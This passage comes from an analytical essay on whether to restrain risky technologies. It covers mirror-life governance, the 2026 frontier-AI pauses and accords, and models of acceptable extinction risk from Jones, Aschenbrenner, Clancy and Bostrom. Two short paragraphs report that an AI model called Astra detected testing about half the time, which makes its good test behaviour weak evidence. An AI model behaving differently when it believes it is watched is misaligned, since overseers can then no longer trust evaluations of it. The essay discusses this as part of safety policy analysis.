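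Mirror cells offer about as good an opportunity for restraint as Collingridge's dilemma ever allows, because experts described the danger before any industry depended on the technology. They also suit the maximin rule better than most cases. Nobody has reliable odds, there is a credible account of how the disaster would happen, and abstaining gives up little, since chemists can make many of the useful molecules without a living mirror cell. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall reached the same conclusion in June 2026, although Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, describes them as fierce supporters of risky experiments on ordinary germs. They held that if an escape could be existential, people must take even the remotest chance of it seriously. As a general rule that would forbid almost everything, but it is reasonable here because the benefits of going ahead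 are so small.

In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published *Mirror Life*, a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life anywhere in the world. It rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing the harms as they appear, because once one organism exists, others could learn to make it and it might be impossible to contain. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the report recommends that the United States approach China first, share its risk assessments openly, and then work with other countries on monitoring and verification. RAND's researchers thought secrecy would fail because the materials and skills are already spread around the world, and that an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

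So far the rules with legal force are American and restrict funding. A policy dated 20 July 2026 prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of research on dangerous biological agents, and Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out a footnote that includes the creation of mirror organisms. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. This is a serious threat to a university, but not to a company or foreign laboratory that takes no American money, and Congress would have to pass a law before the government could regulate private research. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet banned mirror life by law, and that scientists disagreed about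 a ban. The warning in *Science*, the conferences that followed in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and RAND's strategy all depend on persuasion.

Persuasion may be enough for some years, because the work is difficult and few people want to do it. But persuasion will become less reliable as the work gets easier, since one laboratory that disagrees with the rest could create the organism.

### The attempt to slow frontier AI

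Restraint is harder when companies earn money from a technology and governments want it for national power. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks part of the training of models it intended to release, while it improved its security and monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's statement that "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold at the time.

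In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) calls the pause admirable but doubts that such pauses can be relied on. The model concerned, Astra, detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. This is a small-scale Type-2a problem, since each company may prefer that everyone slow down but still not want to go first.

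On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it within hours. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia resisted. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was part of the same effort, and neither it nor the essay was binding.

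Amodei wanted to combine a slower pace with tighter export controls on China, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, which is unsurprising because a country that is behind has little reason to accept a slowdown designed to keep it there. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and President Trump agreed on a line of communication for AI emergencies but not on any slowdown.

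On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also concerns how companies supervise their work, so a company could keep every promise in it without slowing down.

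Anthropic went further on its own when Amodei announced, in a second essay on 30 November, that the company would postpone the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards, not to an accident, and said he would extend it if progress on security was too slow. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the model's abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Only Anthropic's own word holds it to the delay, and smaller experiments continued, which Amodei admitted would recover some of the lost time.

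Amodei now argued that voluntary measures were not enough and proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could forbid the release of one that was too dangerous. Independent experts would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. These proposals were requests to Congress and had no legal force.

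A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI suggested measuring pace by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it would miss much of the danger, because later training can make a model far better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text.

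Some observers suspect the companies' motives. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, the software executive Maya Mikhailov points out that most business customers don't use the newest models, so companies can save billions on training by selling what they already have. New rules could also burden the Chinese and open models that undercut these companies on price. Anthropic went public eleven days before Amodei's second essay, raising $81.3 billion. These interests are a good reason to want outside auditors, but they don't show that a slowdown is a bad idea.

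ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the usual objection to a binding American law, which is that China would overtake the United States. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. That kind of delay allows more testing but doesn't slow the growth of abilities inside the companies. Limits on computing power would slow that growth, but would also reduce the American lead. If the estimates are roughly right, the United States could slow down modestly and stay ahead without waiting for a treaty. A six-week delay by every American company would use up only about a fifth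 of the lead, even if Chinese companies didn't slow down.

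## The costs and risks of holding back

The most serious reply to the argument against gambling is that refusing a technology is also a gamble, because people may die whom it would have saved. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly seven million will die during the six weeks by which Anthropic has postponed its training run, though hardly any of them would have lived if the company had kept to its schedule. But if AI will eventually cure most diseases, delaying those cures would lead to deaths at a comparable rate, and poverty, war and plague would also continue in the meantime.

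One can calculate how much risk a given benefit would justify. Let *V*<sub>1</sub> be the value of the future with the technology if no disaster happens, *V*<sub>0</sub> the value of the future without it, and *p* the probability of a disaster that leaves nothing of value. Using the technology has the higher expected value if (1 − *p*) × *V*<sub>1</sub> is greater than *V*<sub>0</sub>, which means

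*p* < 1 − *V*<sub>0</sub>/*V*<sub>1</sub>

This is the earlier limit *B* / (*B* + *C*) in another form, with *V*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>0</sub> as the benefit and *V*<sub>0</sub> as the loss. A technology that makes the future 10% better justifies a risk of up to 9%, and one that makes it ten times better justifies up to 90%. *V*<sub>0</sub> must include the dangers that remain if people refuse the technology. Suppose the future is worth 1 but has a 20% chance of ending in some other catastrophe, so that *V*<sub>0</sub> is 0.8. A technology that removed this danger, and did nothing else, would justify a risk of up to 20%.

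### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the American economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI, supposing that it raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone. The acceptable level of risk depends mainly on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists express with a number called gamma (*γ*). If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. Whenever *γ* is above 1, no amount of wealth can raise well-being past a certain limit.

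In Jones's simplest model, each year of using the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction, though he admits that he made up the risk. Americans' choices about money and safety imply that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Since the growth rate is ten times the risk, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times consumption. With *γ* at 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity runs a one in three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk they have run is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, growth is only five times the risk, and they should never start, because a year of life is already worth six times consumption.

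In a second model, humanity faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. Jones also considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich, and one that halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The largest acceptable risks of extinction are:

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
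| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The middle row shows why infinite wealth can be worth so little. With *γ* at 2, a year of life is worth 6 units today and 7 with infinite wealth. If the economy didn't otherwise grow, the limit would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would bring half the gain anyway, so the limit is only 7.1%. The ceiling on well-being doesn't apply to extra years of life, so longer lives raise the limit much more.

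The median of 5% in Grace's survey of AI researchers is almost exactly the limit for *γ* = 2 if AI brings only growth. It is clearly too high if *γ* is 3, and clearly acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy.

Giving future generations more weight lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% for *γ* = 2 if AI brings only infinite wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because many more generations would enjoy the longer lives. Jones keeps the birth rate constant in this calculation, so fewer deaths also mean permanently faster population growth. He gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a 50% risk. Both results assume that the death rate would never fall without AI, which is hard to believe over the very long future that makes the 91% possible.

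### Passing through danger sooner

AI is the only extinction danger in Jones's models. If other dangers already exist, standing still is also risky. Aschenbrenner claims in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out the mathematics in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They distinguish state risk, which continues for as long as a dangerous technology such as nuclear weapons exists, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new.

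State risk is the danger of remaining at a given level of technology. If the yearly danger depends only on that level, and will eventually fall towards zero, faster progress reduces state risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. A permanent halt keeps the yearly danger where it is, which makes catastrophe certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The danger might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

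The danger may eventually fall because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Poor people badly need what a risky technology produces. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more output to protect themselves. The risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Expecting a richer future also gives people more to lose, which is a reason to be more careful now.

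In one simulation, which begins in 1949, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years' worth of progress would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, in addition to raising consumption.

This argument for faster growth fails under several conditions:

- **The danger never falls far enough.** In the model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if *γ* is above 1, because otherwise people never become willing to spend enough on safety. Survival is also impossible if technology becomes dangerous faster than extra spending can make it safe. Growth then cannot prevent the catastrophe, and may bring it sooner.
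- **The danger comes from inventing.** If each draw from Bostrom's urn carries its own risk, drawing faster only brings the same risks forward, while stopping avoids the later draws altogether. If several experiments at once are more dangerous than the same experiments one after another, faster growth can raise the total risk.
- **Governments respond badly.** Most of the benefit depends on people buying safety as they get richer. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that a country afraid of conquest will spend money on dangerous weapons however rich it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI might never take precautions if its values became fixed before the danger was clear.
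- **Only the dangerous part speeds up.** If treaties and safety measures improve on their own schedule while weapons research accelerates, the total risk rises.

According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad also objected that an earlier version of the model made consumption the source of the danger, when technology seems a more likely source. In the 2024 version the danger depends on technology, and the risk still rises and then falls.

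In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, concluded from this that risk "is outrun". But the result concerns technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that it is no argument against regulating risky technologies. It is a strong reason not to halt all technological progress, but hardly a reason to oppose a ban on mirror bacteria, since the ban would barely slow the economy.

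### Faster science and engineered germs

Matt Clancy, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether science as a whole should go faster. A funder who makes research more productive brings cures and higher incomes sooner, but also hastens the day when more people can engineer deadly viruses. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) estimates that the social return on an average dollar of science spending is about 70 times that of giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

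In Clancy's model, faster science remains worthwhile even if it brings severe pandemics, as long as civilization survives and the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people a year, which is 12 million at today's population. The forecasts he used from the 2022 tournament were well below that.

The case for faster science is much less clear if it might end civilization. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the specialists' figures imply that faster science is not worth the risk for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold rises to at least 14,000 years.

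A hundred years is a low threshold, since the future is worth four centuries even in Thorstad's model with a 20% risk of extinction every century. It would be worth 14,000 years only if the risk stayed below about 0.7% per century. So someone who trusts the specialists should probably not want to speed up all of science, while someone who trusts the superforecasters should want to unless they expect a long and safe future. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but notes that a delay could be especially valuable if AI is about to provide defences against engineered germs.

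### Superintelligence for people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people now alive. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

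People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. If *p* is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which safety work lowers it (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year), then

best delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 2.5%, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards, about 0.07%. If the result is negative, people should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

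| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points, the chance of dying from something else during that year. If a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, the first year removes five points. After nine years, the risk is about 19%, and another year removes less than two points.

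When Bostrom makes the model more realistic, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, and expecting much better lives after superintelligence shortens it. He thinks safety research will go fastest once the system exists and researchers can study it directly. His recommendation, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

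Bostrom's earlier work, which counts everyone who might ever live, points towards much longer delays. If humanity could last a billion years, waiting one year loses about a billionth of its future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify waiting up to ten million years, provided nothing else could go wrong in the meantime. The 2026 paper cites his 2003 finding that, on this view, even very long delays can be best.

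Humanity should wait less time to build superintelligence if it would remove other extinction risks. Suppose those risks total 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting about 38 years, until the AI risk is around 1%, would give humanity the best chance of survival, compared with a best delay of about nine years, at a risk of 19%, for people now alive. Their best delay is shorter because many of them would die of ordinary causes during a longer wait, and those deaths would not threaten humanity's survival.

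Bostrom does not choose between these views in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a note to the forum version, he says he had planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk but left it for later work. He also appears to have written a reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion, saying that caring only about existing people is not the position he would endorse all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

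### Keeping the option open

People who delay a technology can usually launch it later, but nobody can reverse an extinction, so waiting is more valuable than a simple choice between now and never suggests. Suppose the future is worth 1 without a technology and 1.25 with it, so the largest acceptable risk of extinction is 20%. The actual risk is either 1% or 30%, and both seem equally likely. The average is 15.5%, so launching now is worth 0.845 × 1.25, or about 1.06, which is better than never launching. But if research would reveal the actual risk, people could launch only if it was 1%. Waiting for the answer is then worth half of 0.99 × 1.25 plus half of 1, or about 1.12. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces that value by less than 0.06.

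Jones cites a similar result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harms are partly irreversible. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to allow for pauses. After correcting an error in 2025, he too found that pausing is best in some cases.

Waiting has this value only if people learn something and act on it. Tests may reveal little about a model that can tell when it is being tested, as Astra often could. A delay also permanently closes the option for everyone who dies before it ends. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, drive research into secret military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban that leads to permanent stagnation. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, AI might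 advance more suddenly and dangerously once it ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban could also require surveillance that makes tyranny possible. He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer gives up part of its lead, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

These are good reasons to prefer limited pauses with clear conditions for ending them, but weaker reasons to launch, because people could try again after most of the failures Bostrom lists.

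A second reply is that people may be able to get many of the benefits more safely. *V*<sub>0</sub> should then be the value of the best alternative, which may be much better than the world as it is. If ordinary medical research, helped by narrower AI, could eventually raise life expectancy to 700 years, the limit in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97% to 50%. Bostrom accepts the general point. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that ageing-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, since most people now alive could then expect to live that long.

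In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful techniques can't be separated from harmful ones: "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He was probably right about whole fields, since much of the knowledge behind vaccines also helps people engineer viruses. But mirror-image drugs don't require a mirror bacterium, so at least some useful techniques can be separated from harmful ones. It is much harder to say whether narrow AI could deliver most of the medical advances expected from superintelligence.

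The third reply concerns who gains and who bears the risk. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from faster growth than rich people, so they should accept more risk. Bostrom finds that the old and the sick should usually want superintelligence sooner than the young and the healthy. If superintelligence would add 20 years to every life, someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 71%, but a child with 70 years left should accept at most 22%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept more.

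Averages can hide this conflict. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe could also represent the expected share of people killed. By his simplest calculation, a superintelligence that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and let the other 4% live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Few people would call that a success, and most would never have agreed to it. The average also leaves out anyone who would have been born later.
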